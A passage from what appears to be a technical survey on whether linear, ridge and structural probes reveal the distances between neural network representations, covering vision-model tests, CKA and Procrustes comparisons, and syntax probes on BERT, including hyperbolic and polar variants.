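The first term gives a lower bound on distance, so two inputs whose probe values differ by $\Delta$ must have representations at least $|\Delta| / \|w\|$ apart. There is no upper bound, because $n$, the component of their difference orthogonal to $w$, can have any length without affecting the probe's accuracy.

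Suppose a network stores a number $z$ as the point

$$(z,\ 5\cos 2\pi z,\ 5\sin 2\pi z).$$

As $z$ grows, this point moves along a helix of radius 5 that makes one full turn per unit of $z$. A probe with weights $(1, 0, 0)$ recovers $z$ exactly, just as it would if the network stored $z$ on a straight line as $(z, 0, 0)$, but the distances between points are quite different in the two cases.

| Difference in $z$ | Distance on the straight line | Distance on the helix |
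|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.00 |

On the helix, the representation of 0 is ten times as far from that of 0.5 as from that of 1, and slightly further from it than from that of 10. Someone who knew only that the probe had an $R^2$ of 1 could not tell which column applied. (Distance measured along the helix, on the other hand, would be proportional to the difference in $z$.)

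*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) models the residual stream for a number $a$ as a "generalised helix", made of a term proportional to $a$ plus cosine and sine pairs with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A matrix $C$ maps these nine quantities into the residual stream. Lee and colleagues list GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B as models with such helices. If the fit were exact and the nine columns of $C$ were linearly independent, a linear probe could recover $a$ regardless of the columns' lengths. Those lengths would still affect the distances between the numbers' representations. For example, if the columns for period 10 were long and the others short, the representation of 30 would be closer to that of 40 than to that of 35.

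Anyone who can train a probe has the representations, so they can examine the probe's null space and measure $n$ directly. But papers usually report the probe's score and don't describe the rest of the representation.

### A flat sheet or a curved surface

Kutluozen and colleagues turn this into a question one can test. They consider images generated from a known list of factors, such as the positions of the objects in a scene. A network has a "linear world model" of these factors if its representation is

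$$f(x) = W\tilde z(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $\tilde z$ contains the factors, rescaled to be uncorrelated with unit variance, and the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with them and has little variance compared with $W\tilde z$. Two factors then give a nearly flat sheet. At the other extreme is what they call a kernel machine: a rich nonlinear expansion of the input from which a linear probe can read the factors, although most of the variation has nothing to do with them, or depends on them only nonlinearly. The helix has this second character if one looks only at $z$.

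A probe can succeed on a kernel machine that has learned nothing. Kutluozen and colleagues derive this from the theory of random features. Suppose each coordinate of the representation is a randomly chosen nonlinear function of the input, and that a factor equals some weighted average over all the functions the network could have drawn. With only $d$ of these functions, the same weights give an average over a random sample, and the expected squared error of a sample average shrinks in proportion to $1/d$. For $k$ factors, an error of at most $\epsilon$ is guaranteed with probability $1-\delta$ once

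$$d \ge \frac{k K^2 R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}.$$

Here $K$ bounds the size of the random functions and $R$ measures how complicated the factors are relative to them. With one factor and $K = R = 1$, 2,000 random features are enough for a mean squared error of 0.01 with 95% probability. The theorem applies only to factors smooth enough for the random functions to average to them, so it doesn't guarantee that every property is readable. It also doesn't establish whether real layers are wide enough, which has to be checked case by case.

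### Reverse predictivity, spectral concentration and transfer

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests that a kernel machine can fail even when the probe is perfect.

Reverse predictivity runs the regression backwards. An ordinary probe predicts the factors from the representation, while a reverse probe predicts the whole representation from the factors:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - W_{\text{rev}}\,z(x) - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - \mathbb{E} f\|^2}.$$

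The reverse probe, which predicts the representation from the factors, comes from neuroscience. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) compared vision models with monkeys' visual cortex and found that predictions between two monkeys worked equally well in both directions, but predictions between models and monkeys did not. If 12 coordinates of a 768-dimensional representation contain the factors and the other 756 contain unrelated variation of the same size, the ordinary probe has an $R^2$ of 1 and the reverse probe has an $R^2$ of 12/768, or about 0.016.

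For two inputs drawn at random, the mean squared distance between their representations is twice the total variance, so $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ is also the share of mean squared distance that the factors account for linearly. When it is close to 1, typical distances are close to $\|W_{\text{rev}}(z - z')\|$, and the reverse probe gives the information about distance that the ordinary probe lacks. But a score of 1 doesn't mean that the factors are evenly scaled. A network that stored two factors as $(10 z_1, z_2)$ would score 1, and one would have to look at $W_{\text{rev}}$ to see that the first factor is stretched.

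Linear predictions from twelve factors can span at most twelve dimensions, so $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ cannot exceed the share of variance in the twelve directions where the representation varies most. Kutluozen and colleagues call this share the ceiling and divide $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ by it, which makes it easier to compare networks whose variance is spread differently across directions.

Spectral concentration is the average share of variance in the leading principal components that a linear function of the factors can explain. It uses as many components as there are factors, each rescaled to unit variance. In a linear world model, it is close to 1.

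The transfer test trains an ordinary probe under one condition, such as one style of drawing, and applies it under another. If the network uses the same direction for horizontal position in both conditions, the probe should still work.

The helix shows how to read the first two scores. If $z$ is spread evenly over ten full turns, the ordinary $R^2$ is 1, but the reverse $R^2$ is 0.25 against a ceiling of 0.38, and spectral concentration is 0.05, even though the network has stored only $z$. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that because their tests are linear, a factor stored faithfully along a curve also gets a low score. A low score therefore rules out a flat sheet, but it can't distinguish an orderly curve from unrelated variation.

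### What the tests found

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on a simulation. They drew random points from a square, passed each point's two coordinates through a fixed random map with 256 outputs, and fed the result to a small two-layer network. They left some networks untrained and trained others so that a linear readout would recover the coordinates. Untrained networks reached a forward $R^2$ of about 1 with only about 100 features, in line with the random-features argument.

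At 1,024 features, the trained networks had a forward $R^2$ of 1.000 with or without weight decay. The reverse $R^2$ was 0.99 with weight decay, 0.78 without it, and about 0.2 in untrained networks. Weight decay raises the reverse $R^2$ because the readout needs large weights to recover a number from a direction in which the representation barely varies. Penalising large weights therefore pushes the network to encode the two numbers in directions with high variance.

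The network trained with weight decay mapped the square to an almost flat surface, with 57% of its variance along one of the two numbers and 43% along the other. It therefore stretched one direction about 1.15 times as much as the other, so distances in this network match distances in the square to within roughly 15%. The untrained network bent the square into a saddle, and the probe could not detect the bend.

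Spectral concentration did less well in this simulation. At 1,024 features, it gave the untrained network a score of 0.71, which is high for a network that has learned nothing.

For a real model, they used DINOv3, a family of vision transformers trained on images without labels. They drew 10,000 scenes of four people and two animals, once in an undersea style and once as a Western, and probed for the figures' twelve position coordinates. In the 768-dimensional summary vector of the mid-sized model, the forward $R^2$ was 0.88, which many researchers would take as good evidence for a linear representation. The reverse $R^2$ was 0.18, against 0.02 for the same architecture with random weights. So a linear function of the twelve coordinates failed to account for about four fifths of the mean squared distance between two scenes. Some of that must come from other things that varied, such as skin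 colour and the direction people faced, so it need not all be curvature.

The next table covers more networks, with a ridge penalty (a penalty on large probe weights) tuned separately for each. Each cell gives the trained network's result first and the random network's second, both averaged over the two styles.

| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
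|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 |
| DINOv3, medium | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 |
| DeiT (trained on labels) | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 |
| CLIP (trained on captions) | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 |
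| ResNet-50 (not a transformer) | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 |

Within DINOv3, a linear probe decodes positions better from the large model than from the small one, but positions account for less of the large model's variance. This makes sense for a general-purpose network, which has many other things to represent. Forward scores call for caution, since the probe decodes positions slightly better from ResNet-50 with random weights than from the trained version.

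The raw pixels of the image, shrunk to 32 by 32, are an even simpler baseline. A linear probe on them reaches a forward $R^2$ of 0.995. Their reverse $R^2$ is 0.17 and their share of the ceiling is 0.42, a larger share than any transformer in the table reaches with its summary vector. Averaging medium DINOv3's patch vectors instead gives a reverse $R^2$ of 0.28 and 0.47 of the ceiling, both higher than the pixels' values. Training moves these networks far from their random starting points, but whether the result is a flatter map of the scene than the pixels depends on which vector one reads.

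In the transfer test, the correlation between predicted and true positions in medium DINOv3 (averaged over image patches) fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. With random weights, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. Kutluozen and colleagues consider this the strongest sign that DINOv3 has learned position itself. The evidence is weaker for CLIP, which scored 0.34 across styles, compared with 0.31 for its random version. They report correlations because the scale of the features differs so much between styles that the uncorrected $R^2$ is −58.8. So even when a direction carries over to another style, a step of the same length along it may correspond to a different change in position.

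Results on other image sets were mixed. On two sets of simple shapes against plain backgrounds, random DINOv3 had a much higher reverse $R^2$ than the trained model (0.61 against 0.09, and 0.67 against 0.11). In such images, the factors account for much of the variation in the pixels, and a random network's representations stay close to the pixels. For two of the six combinations of network and benchmark, whether the trained or random version scored higher also depended on how the factors were encoded as numbers.

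Results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, were more like those on the drawn scenes. DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28–36% of the ceiling, compared with 7–11% for random weights.

All of these are vision models, and the results depend on the chosen list of factors. The tests would apply to language models unchanged, but someone would first have to specify which factors a text has.

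### What every probe together can show

If a linear probe with weights $w$ gives outputs that differ by $\Delta$ between $h$ and $h'$, the distance between them is at least $|\Delta|/\|w\|$. The bound equals the distance when $w$ points straight from $h'$ to $h$, because no part of their difference then lies in the probe's null space. All possible probes together therefore determine every distance, provided that the length of each probe's weights is known. Ridge regression penalises this length when fitting a probe, whereas ordinary least squares does not include it in the objective.

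The consequence follows from the textbook formula for ridge regression. Put the representations of $n$ inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$, with the average subtracted. The Gram matrix $K = XX^\top$ contains the dot products of all pairs, and therefore all distances:

$$\|h_i - h_j\|^2 = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}.$$

Let the vector $y$ contain a target value for each input, also with the average subtracted. A ridge probe minimises $\|Xw - y\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$, where $\lambda > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. Its predictions on the same inputs are

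$$\hat y = X(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y = K(K + \lambda I)^{-1} y .$$

Write $H$ for the matrix $K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$. Anyone who knows the predictions for every target knows $H$. Because $I - H = \lambda (K + \lambda I)^{-1}$, the formula can be turned around:

$$K = \lambda H (I - H)^{-1}.$$

The predictions of ridge probes for all targets determine the Gram matrix and therefore every pairwise distance. If the ridge penalty $\lambda$ is unknown, they determine the distances up to a common scale factor.

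This fails without the penalty. For each eigenvalue $s$ of $K$, which is the total variation of the inputs along some direction, $H$ has the eigenvalue $s/(s+\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0$, $H$ has eigenvalue 1 for every direction with any variation, however slight, and 0 for the rest. The unpenalised probes then reveal only the span of the columns of $X$, which is the set of targets a linear probe can fit exactly. Any invertible linear map leaves this span unchanged.

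In the earlier worked example, the first model puts $a$, $b$ and $c$ at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and the second puts them at $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(0,1)$. To keep the calculation simple, the points are uncentred and the probe has no constant term. The target is 1 for $b$ and 0 for the others. An unpenalised probe predicts exactly 1 for $b$ in both models. A ridge probe with $\lambda = 1$ predicts 0.5 in the first and 0.94 in the second, because ridge penalises large weights and a point closer to $a$ needs larger weights to reach the same prediction. Dividing each ridge prediction, before rounding, by 1 minus that prediction gives 1 and 16, the squared distances from $a$ to $b$.

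Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, proved a closely related theorem. They train ridge probes on two networks to predict the same target, then measure the largest disagreement between the probes' predictions over all targets of bounded size. If both representations are scaled to the same total variance, this disagreement is zero exactly when a rotation or reflection turns one into the other, so that all distances agree. Without the ridge penalty, it is zero whenever a linear map relates them.

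This does less to solve the identifiability problem than it appears to, because the recovered distances depend on the choice of penalty. The penalty $\|w\|^2$ is a squared Euclidean length, which was not derived from the network. If one penalises $w^\top M w$ instead, for some positive definite matrix $M$, the same algebra recovers $X M^{-1} X^\top$, which gives distances under a different metric. For example, setting $M$ to the covariance matrix gives the whitened distances.

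Pinning down $H$ also generally takes about $d$ probes with unrelated targets, where $d$ is the layer's dimension. A paper that reports ridge probes for latitude, longitude and sentiment has three. Computing $K$ directly from the representations takes one matrix multiplication, so nobody would measure distances by fitting probes. The derivation is useful because it shows that any information a probing study gives about distance comes from the penalty and from how far the predictions shrink, not from the fact that a probe works.

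The shrinking also affects ordinary probing studies. Kutluozen and colleagues found that random DINOv3 reached a forward $R^2$ of 0.66 with a tuned penalty but only 0.33 with a fixed one. This gap came from the units of the features. The random networks' features had 14 to 29 times less total variance than the trained networks' features, so the same penalty affected them much more.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show what happens to the probe's direction. Along each principal direction, the ridge probe's weight is

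$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}.$$

Without a ridge penalty ($\lambda = 0$), a linear probe can give an enormous weight to a direction with almost no variance because of a tiny covariance with the target. One comparison used a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state random process, with probes trained to predict the ideal observer's belief about the current state. The unpenalised probe had a mean squared error of 0.00009 and read from directions with a variance of about 0.00000001. The ridge probe had an error of 0.004 and read from directions with a variance of about 5. Overfitting to a sample cannot explain the difference, since the data included every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. A successful unpenalised probe may therefore depend on variation that contributes practically nothing to the distances between representations.

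### CKA and Procrustes as statements about readouts

Researchers often compare two networks with scores that look purely geometric, such as CKA and Procrustes alignment. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that many of these scores also summarise how well linear readouts agree. Fit a readout for the same target on each network, take the dot product of the two sets of predictions, and average over random targets whose values for different inputs are uncorrelated. The result is

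$$\mathbb{E}\,[\hat y_1 \cdot \hat y_2] = \text{tr}(H_1 H_2),$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ turn targets into predictions as before. The choice of penalty determines which score this is. If one penalises only the length of the weights, the average, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is linear CKA. If one penalises only the size of the predictions, it is the mean squared correlation from CCA. Penalising both leads to the GULP distance.

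This explains why CCA cannot detect a stretch and CKA can. A CKA of exactly 1 means the two Gram matrices are proportional, so all distances agree up to a single scale factor. But a CKA close to 1 can miss changes in low-variance directions, because high-variance directions dominate the average. Suppose a layer has a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another. Deleting the second direction leaves a CKA of 0.99995 with the original, although any two inputs that differed only in that direction now have the same representation.

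Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between two sets of representations after rotating and reflecting one to match the other as closely as possible. Harvey and colleagues prove that when this distance is small, average readouts must agree closely. Whether close agreement between readouts implies a small distance depends on how many directions the disagreement is spread over, which they measure with the participation ratio. For example, if both representations are scaled so that the distance can range from 0 to 1.41, and the readouts differ by a mean square of 0.02, their bounds put the distance between 0.10 and 0.45 when the participation ratio is 2, its minimum. When the ratio is 50, the distance is between 0.52 and 1. The same average agreement between probes can therefore occur with nearly the same geometry or with a very different one.

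The average also runs over every possible target, including arbitrary ones such as a random number for each input. Harvey and colleagues suggest that a fixed set of meaningful targets may suit some comparisons better. The comparison also depends on how powerful the readouts are allowed to be. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that two representations that differ under rigid transformations may count as identical under more flexible ones. It also finds that similar representations are sufficient but not necessary for similar function.

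In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) raise the separate objection that networks with matching readouts may still be organised differently inside. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and, for some, added a loss term that pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The specialised networks had a CKA of 0.976 with ordinary networks, the same as ordinary networks had with each other. Procrustes alignment and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two networks' lists of pairwise distances, also showed no significant difference over 20 training runs. But a measure of how similarly the neurons group together fell from 0.96 to 0.50.

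By definition, a score that ignores rotations also ignores what individual neurons do, because a rotation of the representation space keeps every distance between inputs but turns each neuron into a mixture of all the others. This matters for claims that two networks work in the same way, but not for claims about the distances between inputs. The specialised networks were also somewhat worse at recognising heavily blurred digits (28% accuracy against 32%), so networks with similar geometry on one set of images did not perform equally well on another.

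## Can a probe be trained to recover distances?

A distance probe learns from pairs of inputs, whereas an ordinary linear probe learns to predict a property of one input at a time. The researcher picks target distances, such as the number of steps between two words in a syntax tree, and trains a linear map so that distances after the map match the targets. Such probes work quite well for words in sentences, calendar dates and objects in a described scene. But the map can stretch the representation space to fit the targets, so a good fit doesn't show that distances in the original space match them.

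### The structural probe

Linguists often describe a sentence with a dependency tree, in which every word except the root attaches to one other word. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on the method, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The word "store" comes right before "was", but the chef, not the store, was out of food. In the tree, "chef" is one step from "was" and "store" is four steps away.

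Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether word vectors contain these tree distances. They studied ELMo, a recurrent language model, and BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words. Neither model had seen a syntax tree in training. For words with representations $h_i$ and $h_j$, their structural probe computes

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2 = (h_i-h_j)^\top B^\top B\,(h_i-h_j).$$

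The matrix $B^\top B$ does the same job as $G$ did for equivalent models: it settles every distance at once, so choosing $B$ means choosing a metric. (If $B$ has a null space, two different vectors can be at distance zero, and the result is only a pseudometric.) The same $B$ has to serve for all sentences. Training adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

$$\sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j) - \|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2\,\Big|,$$

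where $d_T$ is the number of steps between two words in the tree that linguists drew for sentence $\ell$, and $|s_\ell|$ is the sentence's length.

To get a tree for a new sentence, one computes the probe's distance between every pair of words and takes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total length. If the distances were perfectly accurate, this tree would link exactly the words that are one step apart. A second version of the probe matches $\|Bh_i\|^2$ to a word's depth below the root, which gives the links a direction.

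### Why the distance is squared

The loss compares tree distance with squared length because ordinary Euclidean distance can't represent some trees, even very small ones. In a tree with three leaves attached to a centre, each leaf is 1 from the centre and 2 from the other leaves. In Euclidean space, the centre would then have to be the midpoint between any two leaves. The second and third leaves would both lie opposite the first, which puts them at the same point instead of 2 apart.

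The star is easy to embed with squared distances. If the centre is at the origin and the leaves are at $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the squared distance is 1 from the centre to each leaf and $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ between any two leaves.

The same construction works for every tree. Each link gets its own axis, and each word is placed at the sum of the unit vectors for the links between it and the root. The difference between two words then has an entry of 1 or −1 for each link on the path between them and 0 everywhere else, so its squared length is the number of steps. A tree with $n$ words needs $n-1$ dimensions. Reif et al. (2019) interpreted the structural probe in this general way, as an exact embedding of trees in squared distance.

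Squared distance isn't a metric in general. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, which is more than the total of 2 for going through 1. Hewitt and Manning point out that taking the square root afterwards restores a metric and preserves the order of the distances, so the recovered tree is the same. They found that squaring worked considerably better in practice but did not establish why. Squaring also affects how a success should be described, because even if the probe fits perfectly, words four steps apart in the tree are only twice as far apart in the probe's space as words one step apart.

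### The original results

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on parsed sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper text. They report the percentage of tree links that the spanning tree recovers and the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

| Representation | Links recovered | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Words simply chained in order | 48.9% | 0.58 |
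| ELMo's context-free word vectors | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| The same, passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 |

The trained models clearly beat all four baselines. Accuracy stopped improving once $B$ had 64 to 128 rows, so the map could be small even though BERT-large has 1,024 dimensions. These results were good evidence that the models had learned something systematic about syntax.

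Recovering the correct tree was weaker evidence about distance, because a minimum spanning tree depends only on the order of the distances. Suppose three words form a chain, with target distances of 1, 1 and 2, and the probe predicts 1, 1 and 1.1. The recovered tree is perfect, even though the probe places the two end words almost as close together as neighbours. Rank correlation tests the order of all the distances, but it doesn't test their values either.

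Word order may also account for part of a probe's score. Joining each word to the next recovers almost half the links, and an untrained network reaches a correlation of 0.73. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, in newer models too, good average scores leave it unclear whether probes find abstract syntax or rely on other cues. It tests the probes under a range of controlled linguistic conditions.

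### Equivalent models pass the same test

Like ordinary linear probes, structural probes can't be used to distinguish models whose representations differ only by an invertible linear map $A$. If a probe $B$ predicts distances from one model's representations $h$, and a second model's representations are $h' = Ah$, then the probe $BA^{-1}$ predicts the same distances from the second model, because $BA^{-1}h' = Bh$.

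In the earlier worked example, the first model places $a$, $b$ and $c$ at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and the second places them at $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Suppose the tree has $b$ and $c$ each attached to $a$. For the first model, $B = \text{diag}(1, 0.5)$ gives the correct squared distances of 1, 1 and 2. For the second, $B = \text{diag}(0.25, 1)$ gives the same distances. Both probes recover the tree distances exactly, even though the nearest neighbour of $a$ is $b$ in the first model and $c$ in the second.

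Each row of $B$ is a linear probe whose target the researcher did not specify in advance. Penalising large entries of $B$ would break the tie, but the penalty introduces its own metric, as it does with ridge probes.

A successful probe does show that there is a single linear map, the same for every sentence, after which squared distances approximate tree distances. The map can also carry over between languages. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), a thesis, describes experiments on a multilingual version of BERT in which one probe reconstructed tree distances in all the languages tested, so the result is not a fluke of one English corpus.

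### Several metrics on one model

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, rewrote the probe in a way that makes its freedom easier to see. Any matrix factors as $B = UDV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal (rotations or reflections) and $D$ only stretches or shrinks the axes. Since $U$ doesn't change lengths, it drops out of the distance:

$$\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2 = \|D\,V^\top(h_i-h_j)\|^2.$$

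A structural probe therefore rotates the representation space and then weights each of the new axes. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained probes of this form on BERT-large, with a penalty that keeps $V$ orthogonal. They trained the probes to predict distances in syntax trees, distances in WordNet (a database that groups words under more general ones), distances between positions in the sentence, and distances in random trees. For each target, the table gives the rank correlation at the best layer and the number of axes whose weights did not shrink to nearly zero.

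| Target distance | Weights only, no rotation | Rotation and weights | Axes used, of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax tree | 0.51 | 0.84 | 189 |
| WordNet | 0.56 | 0.80 | 263 |
| Position in sentence | 0.44 | 0.98 | 98 |
| Random trees (training data) | 0.15 | 0.22 | 399 |

The first column of results matters for claims about the model's own distances because the probe there keeps BERT's original coordinates and only learns how much weight to give each one. Plain Euclidean distance is the special case in which all the weights are equal. Even with trained weights, the distances fit the syntax tree poorly, and the fit becomes good only when training can also change the axes.

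Probes can also recover quite different distances from the same model. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained probes for all the targets with one shared rotation, the probe for syntactic distance used 126 axes, and the probes for WordNet used none of those 126. Two nouns could therefore be close by one metric and far apart by the other, and there is no more reason to call one of these *the* distance between them in BERT than the other.

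The random trees serve as a control task, which tests whether a probe can learn targets that have nothing to do with the model. A probe might be able to, since $B$ can have over a million entries. In the usual control for part-of-speech probes, each word gets a random tag, and Limisiewicz and Mareček recount that small neural networks learned such tags about as accurately as real ones. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, point out that this control doesn't suit tree distances, because it works on single words and a tree belongs to a whole sentence. Random trees are a better match. The ordinary structural probe reached a correlation of only 0.24 with them, even on the sentences it had trained on, and the orthogonal version reached 0.22. With real syntax, both versions reached 0.84 on new sentences, so memorisation can't explain the main result.

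A probe's results also depend on the choice of linguistic theory, because the "true" distances come from human annotators following a scheme. The 2022 thesis reports that in most languages, BERT and ELMo fit the Universal Dependencies scheme better than a surface-syntactic version of it. This may be evidence about which syntax the models learned, or only about which distances a linear map can fit more easily.

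*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains a standard structural probe with 64 rows on Universal Dependencies, freezes it, and applies it to constructed English sentences to test ideas from minimalist syntax, a theory in which speakers build sentences in stages called phases. A regression at each layer compares the probe's distance between the same pair of words across sentence types, such as "bare" and infinitival clauses. This design is more informative than another accuracy score because a difference in the probe's distance can't simply repeat the training targets if the dependency tree puts the two words equally far apart in both sentence types. That difference could still come from word order or sentence length, so the sentences have to be well matched.

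### The effect of the training loss

A structural probe that recovers 80% of links might miss information the vectors contain. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) observes that the main difference between a probe and a parser (a program for finding syntax trees) is the researcher's purpose. It describes a "perceptron probe" that computes distances with the same kind of matrix $B$ as the structural probe, but $B$ is trained to make the spanning tree correct, whether or not the distances are.

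On multilingual BERT, this change alone recovers far more links in seven of nine languages, with a gain of 11.1 percentage points in English. However, the structural probe is substantially better at ranking distances. The most accurate tree and the most accurate distances therefore come from different metrics on the same vectors, so recovered links alone don't show which metric fits the distances best.

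The same point undermines a well-known claim that BERT encodes syntax non-linearly. White and colleagues replaced the squared distance in the probe with

$$2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is the squared distance that belongs to the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a standard tool for making linear methods non-linear. It has the same number of parameters as the linear probe. Across six languages, it recovered more links in every one: 62.8% against 58.0% in English, for instance, and 57.0% against 48.5% in Tamil. They infer that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly, and note that the formula resembles the attention mechanism.

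The inference doesn't work because the expression above always grows when $\|B(h_i-h_j)\|$ grows, so it orders pairs of words exactly as a linear probe with the same $B$ does. A spanning tree depends only on that order, so a linear probe with that $B$ would recover the same trees. The RBF version did better because its loss led training to a different $B$, not because it could express something that a linear probe can't.

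The likely reason, according to White and colleagues, is that the RBF distance levels off for words that are far apart, so training concentrates on close pairs, which determine the tree. The RBF distance's rank correlation with the true distances fell in English, Finnish and Korean, much as one would expect from a loss that gives little weight to long distances.

### Probing in hyperbolic space

Hyperbolic space poses a more serious challenge to flat distances because trees fit in it more naturally. Its volume grows exponentially with distance from a point, and the number of words in a bushy tree also grows exponentially with depth.

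The star shows the advantage of hyperbolic space. If each link is 5 units long, the three leaves should be 10 apart. When they are spread evenly around the centre, they are 8.66 apart in a flat plane and 9.71 apart in a hyperbolic plane of curvature −1. Hyperbolic space can't fit the star exactly either, for the same midpoint reason, but its relative error shrinks toward zero as the links get longer. In flat space, the relative error stays the same.

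*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to build the Poincaré probe. The probe applies a linear map with only 64 output dimensions to each representation, then maps the result into a ball that models hyperbolic space, and matches squared hyperbolic distances to tree distances.

| Representation | Links recovered: flat / hyperbolic | Rank correlation: flat / hyperbolic |
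|---|---|---|
| Words chained in order | 48.9% / 45.7% | 0.58 / 0.58 |
| ELMo's context-free word vectors | 26.8% / 25.8% | 0.44 / 0.44 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% / 79.8% | 0.83 / 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% / 83.7% | 0.85 / 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% / 85.9% | 0.87 / 0.90 |

The gains are largest for long sentences and for types of link that span many words. Scores don't rise for the two baselines, so the new probe isn't just a stronger parser, though this comparison leaves out the untrained recurrent layer, which had been the strongest baseline. Chen and colleagues also varied the curvature. Scores were best at a curvature of about −1 and approached those of the flat probe as the curvature went to zero. Unlike the RBF distance, hyperbolic distance depends on where two points lie as well as on how far apart they were before the mapping into hyperbolic space, so it can produce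 trees that a linear probe with the same matrix can't.

The same experiments also give a reason for caution. Chen and colleagues trained a depth probe, which matches a word's depth in the tree to its squared hyperbolic distance from the centre of the ball. The bend places a vector of length $r$ at hyperbolic distance $2r$ from the centre, so the hyperbolic depth probe predicts $4r^2$. A flat depth probe predicts the same value if its matrix is doubled. The two probes can therefore represent the same functions, and curvature can't help. Yet with BERT-base, the hyperbolic probe identified the root of the sentence more often, in 91.3% of cases against 88.0%. The difference must come from training, and the flat scores are those Hewitt and Manning had published two years earlier. Training differences could also explain part of the gain of three or four points on the distance task, though the curvature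 sweep suggests they don't explain all of it.

Even if the whole gain is real, it would show only that a linear map followed by a particular nonlinear step predicts tree distances better than a linear map alone. It wouldn't show that BERT's representations lie on a curved surface, because the curvature belongs to the space the probe maps them into. A flat space can also represent any tree exactly, given squared distances and enough dimensions. Chen and colleagues rightly conclude only that the geometry of BERT's syntax "may not necessarily be Euclidean". Measuring the curvature of the representations themselves requires distances that don't come from a target tree.

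### Adding direction to distance

A distance probe can show that "cat" and "chases" are linked, but not whether the cat is the one chasing. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, extended the structural probe so that direction encodes this information. Their polar probe adds a second term to the loss, which pushes the mapped difference vectors of two links to be parallel if the links are of the same type, such as subject and verb, and perpendicular if they are of different types.

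The polar probe separated types of link much better than the structural probe did, with an area under the curve of 95% against 74% (50% is chance). The raw vectors scored 80% without a probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues also measured how many links the polar probe got right in every respect, including type and direction, and found 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 60.6% for the similarly sized Mistral. The polar probe only matched the structural probe at recovering undirected trees.

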